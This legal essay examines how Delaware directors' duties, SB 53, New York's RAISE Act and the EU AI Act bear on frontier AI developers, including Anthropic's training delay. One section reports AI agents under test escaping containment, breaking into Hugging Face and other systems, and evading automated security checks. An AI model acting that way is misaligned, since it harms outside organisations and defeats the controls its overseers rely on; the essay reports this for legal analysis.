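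California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether the state should change the definition. Until legislators change it, a board may lawfully keep a model below 10^26 operations, much as a factory may keep its emissions just under a limit. Staying under an emissions limit at least reduces pollution, but a developer with better algorithms can stay below the threshold and still build a more dangerous model.

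### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final version follows SB 53 closely. IRMI explains that it uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and Davis Polk notes that large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

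The RAISE Act also gives New York's financial regulator broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If the regulator could use that power to require particular safeguards, New York might come closer than California to forbidding some risks. For now the RAISE Act, like SB 53, mainly covers plans, reports and truthful statements.

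Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires outside audits from 2028 and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. An audit would give directors independent evidence of whether the company follows its own framework, but not of whether the framework is strict enough.

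There is no comparable federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill in June 2026 that would have barred state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

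Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would go further. It would require some developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let federal officials intervene in an emergency, according to Darden School of Business' *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). Neither bill appears to have become law by early December.

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so SB 53 binds developers unless Congress or a court sets it aside. If that happened, skipping a California report would no longer be illegal, so Delaware's rule would no longer forbid directors to do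 it.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union asks more of developers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce the risks as well as assess them (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Article 55 also requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales. A company with $40 billion in sales could owe $1.2 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

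A duty to reduce risk is closer to a prohibition than a duty to describe risk is. A developer that finds a serious danger and does nothing about it can break European law even if its reports are honest. But Article 55 does not set an acceptable level of risk, so a developer that has taken some precautions can argue that it has done enough.

Delaware's rule may also not cover foreign laws. If it doesn't, knowingly violating the AI Act would not in itself breach directors' duty of loyalty. Shareholders would have good reason to test this in court after a billion-dollar fine, because the company would have a large loss to recover.

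### AI agents that broke into other organisations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also entered an application on another company's cloud platform and gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability and had reduced the usual safeguards, but nobody had told them to attack outside systems.

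Anthropic also said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and the company later filed an incident report with the Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

Breaking into someone else's computers is usually a crime. KQED quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute as saying that the Hugging Face intrusion would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, if a foreign state had done it on purpose. But the Act's main offences require someone to act knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in.

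Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has demanded documents from both companies. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Neither the suit nor the demand is a finding that a company broke the law.

OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face breach to California. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident and that three of them require actual harm, at a minimum bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.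 Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably involved deception and fell outside what the test was designed to provoke, but doubt that it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, since it injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

KQED's simpler explanation, that SB 53 excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, seems too broad. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill within a closed environment.

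### The European investigations and the research exemption

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over these incidents. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' answers to its questions.

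The companies will probably argue mainly that the AI Act exempts research and testing on models that have not reached the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that OpenAI blamed the intrusion mainly on an internal research model it never released. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules for this reason.

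Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, agreed. Bot Mutiny recounts that he told the broadcaster Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as in service because it had escaped from a test. A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not police the testing itself, but could enforce the Act once an escaped model affected the European market. The official thought this had happened at Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU.

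Scannell's reading fits the exemption's wording better, at least for the unreleased model, but the official's reading fits the Act's purpose, because a break-in does the same damage whether or not the developer has released the model. The exemption may also protect OpenAI less for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the breach and which Arnold and Llerena distinguish from the unreleased model.

As in the TransUnion case, an investigation alone would not show that directors had knowingly broken the law, especially when lawyers openly disagree about what the law covers. Directors who took advice and honestly concluded that the exemption applied would probably not have acted in bad faith, even if a European court later ruled against the company.

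### What directors can say they did not know

OpenAI's account describes warning signs before the breach. In late May, an internal team noticed agents communicating with one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July the company opened a security investigation after an outage, but the leaders handling it did not understand the significance of the agents' activity. The tests resumed, and the intrusion into Hugging Face began within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

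If those signs never reached the board, the directors could say, as Blue Bell's did, that nobody had told them. Shareholders might then sue the officers, who have their own oversight duty, but an officer who honestly failed to understand a warning has not acted in bad faith.

The directors could not use that excuse after another break-in. In August OpenAI publicly called the incident a "warning shot" and said that, without proper safeguards, its agents could take dangerous actions that no human had directed. That warning was clear, and a second intrusion of the same kind would be directly related to it. Boeing's directors were in a similar position after the first crash. Shareholders could prove that OpenAI had recognised the danger by quoting its own report, without needing internal records.

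However, directors can know about a danger without knowingly breaking the law. If OpenAI's directors approved further tests after serious efforts to contain the agents, another escape would look like a failed precaution. Shareholders could more plausibly say that the directors had accepted the lawbreaking if they approved the same tests under the same conditions, knowing that the agents would probably enter other people's systems. OpenAI says it has built more isolated test environments, tightened its monitoring and delayed some training. If the board oversaw those changes in good faith, *McDonald's* suggests that it met its duty even if the changes prove inadequate.

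The incidents are a weaker warning to the boards of other AI developers. As in *Citigroup*, the warning signs came from outside the company, and directors could say that OpenAI's breach showed a problem only with OpenAI's models. That excuse is not very convincing, since OpenAI expects many other companies' models to reach comparable abilities soon. But a court would probably want evidence from inside the directors' own company.

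A company that publishes a candid report thus gives shareholders evidence against its directors, which it could avoid by staying silent. According to KQED, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed containment failures by July. Laseter, a speaker quoted by the Darden School of Business, raised a similar concern about regulation and warned that rules that discourage voluntary reporting could leave both government and industry less informed.

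### AI safety as a central compliance risk

Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that boards should already treat the safety of self-improving AI as an ice cream maker's board would treat food safety. The paper reasons that if a company's main systems depend on such AI, losing control of it would damage every product at once, so the risk is plausibly mission critical. For developers above the threshold of 10^26 operations, SB 53 also creates a legal obligation for the board to monitor.

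A missed report would be some evidence of bad faith but would not by itself prove it. If the board's lawyers had never mentioned SB 53, the lapse would suggest poor governance, but ignoring their advice about the law could support a claim of bad faith. If SB 53 doesn't apply, shareholders would have to rely entirely on what the directors knew about the danger and how they responded.

SB 53 makes this a stronger case than the one against SolarWinds. The law is largely about disclosure, but it is binding and requires a large developer to carry out the safety measures in its framework. A board that never asks whether the company is doing so has failed to monitor a legal obligation central to the business.

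Directors may deliberately save money on anything the law does not require, so choosing to save it is evidence of bad faith only if they knew they had a duty to spend it. This makes another part of the argument weaker, namely Stanford Law School's view that bad faith is easier to show because thorough monitoring is expensive and companies deliberately choose to do without it.

Harvard's Center for Ethics suggests that industry standards might show a duty to act even where no law applies. *SolarWinds* gives that idea little support. Federal guidance on managing AI risk is voluntary, and Stanford Law School accepts that it isn't positive law. But a developer that commits in its SB 53 framework to following that guidance must do so.

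Pierluigi Matera, a corporate law scholar, argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that AI leaves the oversight duty unchanged but alters how people prove good faith. He mainly discusses companies that use AI to monitor for misconduct. Their directors cannot consciously ignore a warning the software never produced, but they can ignore signs that the software is failing.

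Matera's point also applies to AI developers, because they use automated systems to monitor their own models. According to The Next Web, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, investigated the Hugging Face breach and found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. A board that learns of such a finding has reason to ask whether it can trust its usual reports.

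No Delaware court appears to have ruled on any of these arguments. *Operational AI Washing*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Akerman, reports that there are still no final Delaware decisions applying the oversight duty to failures of AI governance. Stanford Law School knew of no shareholder suit that had even made such a claim.

### Three boards

Three hypothetical Delaware companies are each about to release a new model trained with more than 10^26 operations. All three are large developers under SB 53.

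Board A learns that the risk summary SB 53 requires will take three more weeks. Releasing the model now would earn an extra $90 million, and the maximum penalty for the missing summary is $1 million. The company's lawyers confirm that the law requires the summary before or at release, and the directors release the model without it.

Directors who knowingly have their company release a model in violation of the law breach their duty of loyalty, even if the penalty is civil, the release is profitable and the model is safe. Easterbrook and Fischel would have allowed directors to break the law for profit in this way, but Delaware law forbids it.

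Shareholders might still recover nothing. Under the net loss rule, the $90 million gain would cancel out the $1 million penalty. If the model later caused a disaster, the shareholders would also have to show that the missing summary caused their loss, but the company might well have released the same model three weeks later with its paperwork complete.

Board B's staff estimate a 1% chance that the model will help someone cause 100,000 deaths, or 1,000 expected deaths. The directors read the assessment, question the staff who wrote it and decide that the profits and benefits justify the risk. The company publishes an accurate summary, files every report and follows its framework, which does not rule out a risk of this size.

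The rule against knowing illegality does not obviously apply to these directors, although they have accepted a far greater danger than any Board A is known to have accepted. SB 53 permits the release. The oversight duty doesn't prevent it either, because the directors had a reporting system and used it, and under *ProAssurance* the board decides how to respond to a business risk. Shareholders would have to show that the release was unlawful in some other way, perhaps as a reckless crime or as negligence that the directors recognised.

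Board B's legal position depends on what the company told the public and what it committed to in its framework. If the company said that the risk was negligible, it would probably violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements, and directors who approved the statement would, like Board A, have knowingly broken the law. The same would be true if they released the model after the company had promised in its framework not to release such a model. They could avoid this by changing the framework first and publishing their reasons. If the company released the model in Europe, it would also have to show that it had done enough to reduce the risk.

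The company could tell the public much less about the danger by using the model only internally. SB 53 would then require a summary for the Office of Emergency Services but no public report on a new release, and California exempts those summaries from its public records law.

Board C receives no reports on catastrophic risk. It has no committee responsible for the subject and no regular time to discuss it, and no one has told managers to raise it. The board's situation closely resembles that of Blue Bell's board. A framework that managers file with the state would help the directors no more than Blue Bell's sanitation manual did.

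SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework and pass employees' warnings to the directors every quarter, which gives shareholders legal obligations to cite against the board. Directors who knew of these obligations and never asked about compliance or the warnings would have a hard time claiming good faith. The shareholders' claim would be strongest if the company had ignored its own framework and a disaster followed, because an attentive board would have had to stop the violation. If the company had faithfully followed a weak framework, better oversight of its compliance would not have prevented the disaster.

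The claim would also be much weaker if Board C's company had trained its model with fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 53 would then not require a framework for the model, and only the employees' warnings would connect the danger to a legal duty.

Board C's directors could largely protect themselves by scheduling a serious briefing every quarter. If the staff told them at one of these briefings that the model had a 1% chance of causing 100,000 deaths, they could still lawfully release it, as Board B could.

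## Anthropic's training delay: turning down lawful profit

A board is free to delay a dangerous model even when the law would let it go ahead. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. Anthropic's shares had begun trading eleven days earlier, after a record $81 billion share sale, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

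Amodei said Anthropic needed the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. He said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable ones.

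No law appears to have required any of this.

### How much the delay changes

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may set the technology back by much less than that. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used its model to estimate that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

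The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic keeps to it. Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Like Lifland, they used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two sets of estimates aren't independent.

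These estimates measure only time. They leave out whatever the public gains if the next model is harder to steal or better aligned, which was the point of waiting.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks developers should stop altogether and finds the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs, which outsiders can't easily check. Directors' duties give critics no way to demand a longer delay, and they give disappointed investors little power to prevent even a short one.

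### Why a shareholder suit would probably fail

As of early December, no shareholder appears to have sued over the delay. A shareholder who sued would have to overcome the business judgment rule, which protects a decision to decline a risk as fully as a decision to take one. In *Citigroup*, Chandler refused to judge whether a bank had taken too much risk, and a judge deciding whether Anthropic had taken too little would face the same problem of hindsight bias.

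*Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968) shows how far the protection goes. A shareholder of the Chicago Cubs sued because the directors would not install lights at the team's ground, although almost every other major league team played night games to attract bigger crowds. He said that Philip Wrigley, the majority owner, thought of baseball as a daytime sport and worried about the effect of night games on the neighbourhood. An Illinois appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit because the shareholder had not alleged fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. It added that a declining neighbourhood might eventually hurt the club too. The ruling does not bind Delaware's judges, but they apply much the same presumption.

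Anthropic's directors could offer stronger business reasons than Wrigley's. A stolen model could end up with a competitor, and a dangerous one could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay announcing the delay, also argues that responsible practices help the company recruit.

The shareholder would also have to show that asking the board to sue would have been futile. Sincere concern about safety doesn't give a director a personal stake in the decision. In the Facebook case, a shared belief that founders should keep control did not disqualify directors from judging a claim against Zuckerberg.

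The shareholder would also struggle to prove a loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or nearly $8 billion every six weeks. But Anthropic kept selling its existing models, so the delay cost it at most part of what the next model would have earned. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

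### What directors of an ordinary company can't say

In an ordinary Delaware company, directors can lose some of this protection by announcing that they are not trying to benefit shareholders at all. Chandler dealt with such directors in *eBay Domestic Holdings v. Newmark* (2010). Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled craigslist, a classified advertising website that charged for very few of its listings. After eBay, which owned about 28% of the company, started a competing site, Newmark and Buckmaster responded with a plan that would have heavily diluted eBay's stake if it bought more shares. They defended the plan as a way to preserve craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths.

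Chandler struck it down. He wrote that directors who choose a for-profit company must promote its value for the shareholders, and that "the 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." Directors may look after other people's interests, but only if doing so eventually leads to some value for shareholders.

His ruling is narrower than that language suggests. Delaware courts examine defences against a shareholder or bidder more strictly than ordinary business decisions, and eBay had not asked him to make craigslist charge for more of its listings. The company could keep turning down that revenue.

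Directors of Alphabet or Meta could therefore delay a model for six weeks if they thought a safer model would be worth more in the long run. They would take a legal risk if they declared that the delay would leave the company permanently poorer and that they chose it purely to protect strangers. Amodei comes fairly close to such a declaration when he writes that Anthropic has often "given up revenue" to make choices that fit its mission. He can say this with less legal risk because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation.

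### What a public benefit corporation adds

Section 365 of the Delaware Code requires Anthropic's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and the public benefit named in its charter. In its share-offering documents, Anthropic defines that benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. The directors may decide that the danger to other people justifies a real loss to shareholders, so they don't have to present a safety delay as a way to make money.

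The statute also makes that decision hard to challenge. Directors satisfy their duties in striking the balance if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and reach a decision that someone "of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve. Unless the charter provides otherwise, directors without a conflict who get the balance wrong have not acted in bad faith or disloyally for purposes of an exculpation clause.

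A public benefit corporation differs most from an ordinary company when someone offers to buy it. Once directors of an ordinary company decide to sell control for cash, Delaware law requires them to seek the best price. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, told Ortutay that Twitter's directors could not have turned down Elon Musk's high offer in 2022 merely because they distrusted him with the platform. Directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh what a buyer would do with the company, which might matter a good deal if the buyer planned to abandon the company's safety work.

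But section 365 protects a bold decision as much as a cautious one. If Anthropic's directors had studied the danger in January, weighed it against the expected benefits and started training anyway, they would probably have met the standard. They would have failed to strike a balance if they had ignored the people at risk altogether. The section requires directors to consider danger from lawful conduct, which ordinary corporate law does not clearly do, but it sets no limit on how much danger they may accept.

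### "Obliged" and "may"

The American Law Institute drew the same distinction for ordinary companies in section 2.01 of its *Principles of Corporate Governance* (1994). A company's objective should be to increase profit and shareholder gain. The company is "obliged" to act within the law even when doing so would reduce its earnings. It "may" weigh ethical considerations that people reasonably regard as appropriate to responsible business and devote a reasonable amount of money to public welfare.

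The institute explained that people who run companies are as morally bound as anyone else, and that it would be unwise to stop them from acting on ethical grounds. But it did not make acting ethically a legal duty. Its principles don't bind Delaware courts, and *eBay* gives less room to directors who openly put ethics ahead of shareholder value. In practice, Delaware directors get most of their freedom from the business judgment rule, under which they don't have to prove that a cautious decision will be profitable.

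The hypothetical Board A had to wait until its legally required risk summary was ready, however safe the model was and however much money the delay would have cost, because directors may not choose to break the law. Anthropic's directors would have broken no law by refusing to wait, so the decision was theirs, even if the extra six weeks would have made the model much safer.

A developer can give up some of this freedom by making a promise that SB 53 enforces. Amodei hopes to formalise Anthropic's voluntary steps over time. If Anthropic put the 14-day wait into its SB 53 framework, its directors could not knowingly have the company skip the wait for a model the law covers without first openly changing the framework.

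### Competition and the trouble with agreeing to slow down

Competition makes it expensive for a company to use its freedom to wait. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors in its share-offering documents that it will not slow down on its own and that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI. A month later it did slow down on its own, though only a little.

A board that thinks the work is dangerous can still have a reason to continue. One reader of StanislavKrym's post gave invented odds of 80% that things go well if your company leads and 60% if a rival does. On those odds, stopping alone would make disaster more likely. The argument depends on the company being right that it is safer than its rivals, and every company has an interest in believing that. If each board reasons this way, none of them stops, and the business judgment rule protects them all.

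AI companies could try to slow down together, but antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors. In September 2026 Amodei called for an industry slowdown, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed. AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that within a week four paying subscribers had sued the companies, claiming that they had made an illegal deal that would reduce the value of AI subscriptions. The subscribers sued as customers, not shareholders, and did so before Anthropic's training delay.

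Public statements of support are not necessarily an agreement. If the companies made one, a safety motive might not make it lawful. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because price competition would lead to unsafe structures. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said companies need not wait for an exemption before they begin.

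The rule against knowing illegality could therefore work against safety. Directors may have their own company give up profit to reduce a lawful danger, but they may not knowingly have it join an illegal agreement for the same purpose, unless a court accepts a defence such as necessity. As in other cases of disputed law, honest reliance on legal advice would probably protect them.

### Investors, and who can replace the board

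The rise in Anthropic's shares suggests that investors did not mind the delay, but this is weak evidence. Nolan reports that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated that weekend, and these may have affected the price. Investors may also react differently to a year-long delay. Before the share sale, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors would pay less for the shares because the company has to consider more than their returns.

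Shareholders who can't win in court can usually vote directors out. Anthropic has made this unusually difficult. Its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so outside investors can't replace the board without them. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects three of the seven directors. The founders and other shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but Ortutay reports that appointing or removing that director requires the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control.

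Anthropic created the trust to supplement its status as a public benefit corporation (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Section 365 lets directors put safety ahead of profit, and the trust is meant to help choose directors who will. But the trust can't order a delay. Gadinis points out that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to remove them, and might not be able to remove a majority. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

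Formal power can also fail under pressure. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that then controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, he returned within days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. A Harvard paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter examines bodies that can override investors to protect a company's mission. According to Fortune (2026), only three for-profit businesses have ever had such a body, and only Anthropic's arrangement has not yet failed.

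### People in danger have little power to sue

The people with the most to lose from a bad decision can't enforce section 365. It requires directors to weigh these people's interests, but directors owe them no duty. Only shareholders may sue over how directors balance the interests, and in a listed company they must together hold 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

Outsiders can sue a developer whose negligence injures them. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that companies should remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability can't ensure safety by itself.

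Liability comes too late, because federal courts generally require a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, and a small chance of a catastrophe that threatens everyone may not qualify. After a catastrophe, the company may be unable to pay. If a model helped someone kill 100,000 people and courts awarded $10 million for each death, the total would be $1 trillion. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October, according to Mowshowitz. Even after adding the whole $81 billion from its share sale, it could pay only about a fifth of the damages.

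People who fear such a disaster could pool their money, buy $2 million of Anthropic's shares and sue over the balance its directors struck. They might win if the directors had never considered the danger, but if the directors had considered it and gone ahead, the suit would probably fail for the same reasons as an investor's suit over the delay.

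## Should the rule reach lawful conduct that is gravely dangerous?

Board B, the hypothetical board that lawfully released an AI model with a 1% chance of helping someone kill 100,000 people, probably breached no duty under current Delaware law. A court could extend the rule against knowing illegality to cover such conduct by holding that directors are disloyal if they knowingly seek profit in a way that gravely endangers the public, even if no law forbids it. The reasons for the existing rule only partly support this extension, because most of them apply only when directors break a law.

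### How far the reasons for the rule extend

Strine's main reason in *Massey* was that the state lets people form companies only for lawful business, so directors have no authority to choose lawbreaking. That reason doesn't extend to dangerous conduct that is lawful, because directors who choose it are using a power the state gave them, even if the law is badly out of date. Delaware could grant charters on stricter terms, but its legislature would have to amend the statute, which requires only that a company's business be lawful.

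Bubb and Cohen's reason is that a prohibition reflects legislators' judgment that the harm outweighs the gains. If legislators have never considered a new technology, directors have no such judgment to follow, but they also can't cite one as an excuse. A coal company can say that legislators studied the dangers of mining and decided which to allow, but the maker of a new technology often can't. Its staff may know far more about the danger than any official.

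AI developers are somewhere in between. California's legislators considered catastrophic risk when they passed SB 53, and they required plans and reports without setting a limit on the danger. A board could say the legislators decided against a limit, but they may have thought they didn't yet know enough to set one.

The rule's protective purpose gives the strongest reason to extend it to lawful conduct that is gravely dangerous. Strine wrote that mine safety law exists to protect miners, and Bubb and Cohen quote his remark that such laws address companies' incentive "to generate externalities in their pursuit of profits", meaning harms that fall on other people. Methane kills miners whether or not a statute requires ventilation, and people need protection most when the law does not yet address a danger.

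However, Strine was explaining why directors must obey a law that does nothing for shareholders. He didn't suggest that they owed miners any protection that legislators had not required. By itself, the protective reason also covers too much. Cars, alcohol and prescription drugs kill many people every year, and companies may sell them because society accepts those deaths in return for the benefits. A rule based on protection needs some way to identify the unacceptable dangers, as the mine safety statute did in *Massey*.

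### When harm to others is a wrong to the company

Anyone who wants to extend the rule must also persuade Delaware's judges that harm to outsiders is a matter for corporate law. Two of those judges recently disagreed about this in cases less than seven weeks apart.

*When Does an Officer's Sexual Harassment of Employees Constitute a Fiduciary Breach?* (Weinstein, Richter and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier case, *Brola v. Lundgren*. Alex Brola and Christopher Lundgren founded Credit Glory and were its only shareholders and directors. Two employees whom Lundgren had sexually harassed won judgments of $1.35 million against him and the company jointly, and $235,000 against each separately. Brola then sued Lundgren on the company's behalf to recover its losses.

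Will dismissed the suit on 1 December 2025. She considered the harassment to be personal misconduct rather than an abuse of the powers of Lundgren's office. The employees had already obtained a remedy under employment law, and she thought Brola's argument would turn bad faith into "a general morality code". She wrote that if every selfish wrong by an officer were disloyal, a fistfight in the breakroom would be too.

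In *Los Angeles City Employees’ Retirement System v. Sanford*, McCormick (2026) declined to follow her. A shareholder of the real estate company eXp alleged that some of its agents had drugged and raped other agents at company events. According to the complaint, Glenn Sanford, the founder and chief executive, made money from two of the accused agents’ sales and covered up the reports, while other directors ignored warnings. McCormick allowed the claims against Sanford and the directors to continue.

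She noted that her case was different because it concerned a cover-up, but she still considered and rejected all of Will's arguments. Employees are among a company's resources, she reasoned, and an officer who abuses them for selfish purposes is disloyal, much like one who embezzles its money. Employment law doesn't change this, just as federal regulation of aircraft and food did not prevent the suits against Boeing's and Blue Bell's directors. She relied on the obstacles to derivative suits to limit the duty, since lawyers who get paid only if they win will not sue over one fistfight.

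Bubb and Cohen contrast *Brola* with *Massey*. In *Massey*, Strine thought corporate law should reinforce mine safety law because that law protects outsiders, whereas in *Brola*, Will thought corporate law should not intervene because another body of law already protected the employees.

Both recent cases concerned conduct that was already illegal, so neither decides whether the rule reaches conduct that is gravely dangerous but lawful. Will's point that the victims had a remedy elsewhere would be weaker if no other law covered the harm. She also accepted that corporate law governs the "oversight of enterprise level risks" (quoted in Morris James 2026), and a catastrophe that could destroy the company is surely such a risk.

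McCormick's broad view of loyalty is of limited help here. She asks whether the people in charge were trying to serve the company, and Board B released its model to make the company money. Her approach might reach a chief executive who rushed out a dangerous model to beat a personal rival, knowing it was bad for the company, even if the release was lawful, but it would not reach one who took the same risk for the company's profit. McCormick also refused to extend the oversight duty to eXp's controlling shareholders, because that would have meant making new law.

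Brola appealed, and his brief reached the Delaware Supreme Court in February 2026. The appeal could resolve the split, according to Bloomberg Law's *Exec Harassment Derivative ‘Earthquake’ Meets Delaware Justices* (2026). In August, Bubb and Cohen still described the split as a matter for the appeal courts to settle.

The underlying question is whether the oversight duty should also encourage good corporate citizenship. Glasscock asked it in 2020 in *Teamsters Local 443 v. Chou*, the suit over AmerisourceBergen's contaminated syringes, where he reminded himself that any money recovered would go to the company and not to its victims. Bubb and Cohen object to his leaving the answer to academics, because Delaware's judges created the oversight duty and are responsible for deciding how far it reaches. They are right that judges can't avoid the question, since judges have to decide which complaints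 may proceed. But even a judge who wanted to encourage good citizenship would need to know what a good corporate citizen does about lawful conduct that is dangerous but has large benefits.

### A duty to monitor grave dangers

The most modest extension would require boards to make a good-faith effort to learn about lawful dangers that could kill many people. Claire Hill, a law professor, argues for something similar in *What Should Caremark Encompass?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. She notes that the most successful oversight claims have involved vivid harm to outsiders, as in the Boeing and Blue Bell cases, and that the damage to those companies' finances and reputations may have been worse than the legal consequences. In her view, a plausible purpose of the oversight duty is to prevent harm to outsiders, whether legal or illegal, that would badly damage the company.

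Some of the courts' language is broad enough to support her. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) quotes a description of red flags as signs that a company is "violating the law or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma". Robert Bishop and Frank Partnoy go further in an unpublished paper that McCormick cites. They argue that derivative suits matter more when the threat to human life is greater.

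Such a duty would cover a board like Board C, which received no reports on catastrophic risk, even if the company's model fell outside SB 53. The main objection, as in *Citigroup*, is that courts would judge boards in hindsight. A court could reduce this problem by limiting the duty to dangers that the company's own staff had identified, before the disaster, as capable of killing many people. But companies might then discourage staff from putting such warnings in writing.

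Hill instead answers that the oversight duty concerns only the board's process, so directors who follow a good one need not fear liability. This makes the extension safer for directors but also limits what it can achieve. A second Boeing case shows how little a board may need to do. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's board created a committee on aerospace safety. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing jet in midair, and shareholders sued again. The Court of Chancery dismissed their suit on 13 August 2026. Wachtell Lipton (2026) writes that Delaware law demands a good-faith effort from directors, but "neither omniscience nor infallibility."

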